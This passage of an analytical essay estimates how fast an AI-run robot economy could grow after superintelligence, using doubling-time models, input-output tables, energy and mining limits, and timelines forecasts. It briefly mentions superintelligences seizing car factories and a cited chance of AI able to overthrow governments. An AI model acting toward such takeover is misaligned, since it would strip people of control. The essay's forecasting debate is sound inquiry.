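The sum never passes six years, however many doublings it includes. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling, the total is two years, and if it takes five doublings, the total is ten. (These totals are slightly high, because the growth rate would really rise a little with each doubling instead of jumping after every third. In the three-doubling case, that would give just under five years.)

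If the calculation is taken literally, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. This can't happen, and Davidson and Hadshar say they ignore resource limits for simplicity. They suggest animals as a guide to the top speed, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. A top speed hardly affects the date, though. In the three-doubling case, the first three doublings take half of the six years, and robots would be doubling almost as fast as rats only after five and a quarter years.

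A superintelligence that learned better than human firms would start with faster doublings. Suppose it gets the one-time tenfold gain that Davidson described to Kokotajlo. If cost halves every three doublings, the gain cuts cost to 46% of its previous level and makes each doubling a little over twice as fast, so the six years shrink to 2.8. If the AI learns ten times as much only from robots made after it takes over, they shrink to slightly over three.

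The table also shows when factories would reach the scenario's million robots a month, starting from 100,000 robots. (According to Forethought, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025.)

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Growth becomes infinite after | With a tenfold learning gain | A million robots a month after | With a tenfold learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 months | 1.9 years | 2 months |
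| 3 | 6 years | 2.8 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Cost never falls | Never | Never | 7 years | 7 years |

The two-month figures are not believable, because they require the first doubling, including new factories, to take five weeks. In the bottom row, yearly doubling would reach a million a month in seven years, even if nobody learned anything from making robots.

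The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as learning. If cost halved every three doublings, factories would reach a million robots a month after 4.5 years if the first doubling took one year, and after nine if it took two. Nine years is close to Patel's ten, although his milestone is different. So someone could accept everything Kokotajlo says about learning and still expect most of a decade to pass, because they doubt that the number of robots would initially double in a year.

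*AI 2027* reaches its target sooner because its superintelligences take over car factories rather than starting from 100,000 robots. To make a million robots a month from the outset, they would need as much capacity as an economy of 12 million robots that doubles every year. Car factories may have that much capacity in some respects, since a million robots weighing 60 kg each contain about as much material as 40,000 cars, and the world makes around 90 million vehicles a year. Precision gears are a harder problem because carmakers have no spare capacity to make them.

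Davidson and Hadshar also expect a stage before the robots, in which AI directs human workers through phones with cameras and microphones. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive, tripling output through better management and moving office workers into manual jobs. The threefold gain from management seems optimistic for the first year or two, since the Indian textile plants gained only 17% in their first year with consultants. A superintelligence would have more to teach than the consultants did, but the workers would still have to change their habits.

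### Growth without better learning

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes only AI that can do the work people do, including through robots, at a competitive cost, and doesn't assume superintelligence or any new technology.

He uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. Suppose, for example, that an economy makes only machines and steel. Building a machine takes six months of another machine's time plus a tonne of steel, and making that steel takes six more months of machine time. Each machine can therefore produce one more per year, so the stock of machines doubles every year if nobody consumes anything. If people consume half of the output, the stock grows by half each year and doubles in about 20 months.

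Binder does the same calculation for 402 American industries, with tables from 2017. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months, as in the small example. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

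These doubling times are for the automated part of the economy, which starts very small. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder's estimate assumes no learning advantage for AI, so a robot economy within about a decade may not require one. Superintelligence could make the doublings faster. However, the estimate also assumes that AI can run all 402 industries as well as their present staff do. If the necessary know-how is unwritten or secret, AI would have to learn or buy it before the yearly doubling could start.

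### Energy, materials and repairs

Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that energy limits how fast robots can multiply. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. Capacity would double in about eight months if all the energy from panels went into making more panels, or in about 17 months if robots and other factories used half of it. So with today's panels, yearly doubling is close to the limit and monthly doubling is impossible.

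Other readers replied that this limit comes from today's panels, not from sunlight. Duckweed, a small floating plant that grows on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Epoch AI mentions a more practical example. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in weeks. The design is still on paper, and someone would have to get it working.

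Fossil fuels could also supply energy early on. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, while coal and gas would last much longer. At today's costs, an economy that chose not to burn them would take closer to two years than one to double. In the robot model, a two-year first doubling adds 4.5 years to the time needed to reach a million robots a month. A tenfold gain in learning saves less time than that. Climate policy could therefore affect the date as much as the quality of the AI does.

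Raw materials are another possible limit, since robot factories would push up their prices. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. One reader disputed this, pointing out that for most of history people lived near the limit of what their land could feed. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even if its costs rose tenfold, it would take less than a tenth of the total.

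But opening a mine takes time as well as money. New copper mines commonly start producing more than ten years after the discovery of the deposit, and exploration and permits take up much of that time. A superintelligence could get more out of existing mines while it opened new ones, and it might need no new mines in the first year or two. The delay could well matter once output had doubled several times.

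Construction time is also a serious objection to very fast doubling. Forethought says that factories now take one or two years to build, and that doubling robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar add that converting existing factories would avoid much of this delay at first. They also accept that buildings or machinery could hold everything back if they improved more slowly than robots. Such a bottleneck would weaken forecasts of weekly doubling more than forecasts of the early years. Even if each doubling always took at least six months, factories in the three-doubling case would still reach a million robots a month after four and a half years.

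Robots also have to last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, about when AI could sustain itself and keep growing without people. This is essentially Patel's milestone. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Both forecasts count from today, so they include the time it takes to develop good enough AI.

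Lee doubts that a robot makes economic sense if its elbow motor wears out every week. He recalls that small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. They worked well but still haven't spread that far, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots.

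According to Binder's tables, robots and chips make up so little of an automated economy's output that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow its growth. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs roughly ten times as much per year of work, so the economy could tolerate robots that last six months instead of five years. Robots that last a week would cost about 260 times as much per year of work as five-year ones, an increase that Binder's result doesn't cover.

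Lee also worries about the last 1% of each job. A robot might do nearly everything at a mine in Chile, but a person would still have to be there to do the rest. This matters much less for building a million robots a month than for running an economy with no humans. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Some of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast of one year and Lee's of decades therefore comes from different milestones, not from different views of AI.

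They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if all the chip industry's employees vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, everyone else could need decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replies that AIs would already have trained on this work, because automating it is profitable, or would be good enough at learning to work it out by trial and error. The second reply works only if the AI learns a lot from each failed batch of chips, because each batch takes months. At four months per batch, the restart takes one year if the AI needs three attempts and ten years if it needs 30.

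### How hard is the technology?

Estimates for robots can start from existing robots, but nanotechnology has no production record. Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become but have neglected how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but is less sure that enough clever workers could then build nanotechnology in a couple of years.

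The industrial explosion seems neglected. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why it gets about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion does.

Epoch AI proposes that some researchers choose a technology, define it precisely, state what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimate how long development would take. The essay gives no such estimate, and its writers know of only one public example, Binder's solar design. They consider economic growth a poor guide, since the economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone being able to upload a brain. Fruit flies prove that something physical can double quickly, but not that machines built by AI would.

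Epoch AI's best evidence that such studies can work is historical. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples. They also show that a design can be right but be of very little help in predicting the date. A forecast would have needed the number of engines that would explode on the test stand, which couldn't be calculated from Tsiolkovsky's equation.

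Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts, which avoids having to predict what a superintelligence would think of. If these AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people could at least move on to arguing about which extra abilities would be enough.

For a crude version of this exercise with robots, suppose the AI first has to develop a robot good enough to build others, in successive rounds, before it starts to multiply it. The rows below use six-week rounds, as for the pump, or 13-week rounds, the average gap between Starship flights. All rows but the first assume 100,000 robots at the start and a cost that halves every three doublings.

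| Assumptions | Developing the robot | Reaching a million a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 six-week rounds; car factories converted in a year | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 9 six-week rounds; first doubling in a year; tenfold learning gain | 1 year | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 9 thirteen-week rounds; first doubling in a year; no learning gain | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 20 thirteen-week rounds; first doubling in two years; no learning gain | 5 years | 9 years | 14 years |

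None of these assumptions is absurd, and the totals differ by almost a factor of ten. To get the first row down to one year, the AI would have to convert the factories while it was still developing the robot, much as manufacturers made Covid vaccines before the trials had finished. It would then risk equipping the factories for a robot that didn't work.

Better learning shortens the total by reducing the number of rounds and speeding up the doublings. In the 6.8-year case, a tenfold learning gain would save 2.6 years, and needing four rounds instead of nine would save another 1.2. Together they would bring the total down to about three years. To do much better, the AI would have to shorten each round or start with more factories.

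### When the clock starts

All of these periods begin when the necessary AI arrives, and most of the recent revisions to forecasts are to that date. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI has certain abilities from the time until it affects the physical world. The two are easy to confuse when a forecaster announces "shorter timelines".

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029.

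The forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by about as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

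In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

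Not everyone has moved that far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, so he sees the physical build-out as part of what makes AI capable.

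If superintelligence arrives between 2027 and 2030 and the robot economy takes another one to 12 years, the robot economy could arrive at any time from 2028 to 2042. Uncertainty about what happens after superintelligence accounts for 11 of the 14 years in that range.

An earlier start could even make the second period longer, because people are still building robots and factories, and a superintelligence that arrived sooner would have fewer to use. If the number of humanoid robots doubled every year, a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 would start with an eighth as many as one that arrived in 2030. It would need three extra doublings to catch up, each taking about a year at first. It would reach a million robots a month sooner only if it could double the number of robots faster than people would have without it.
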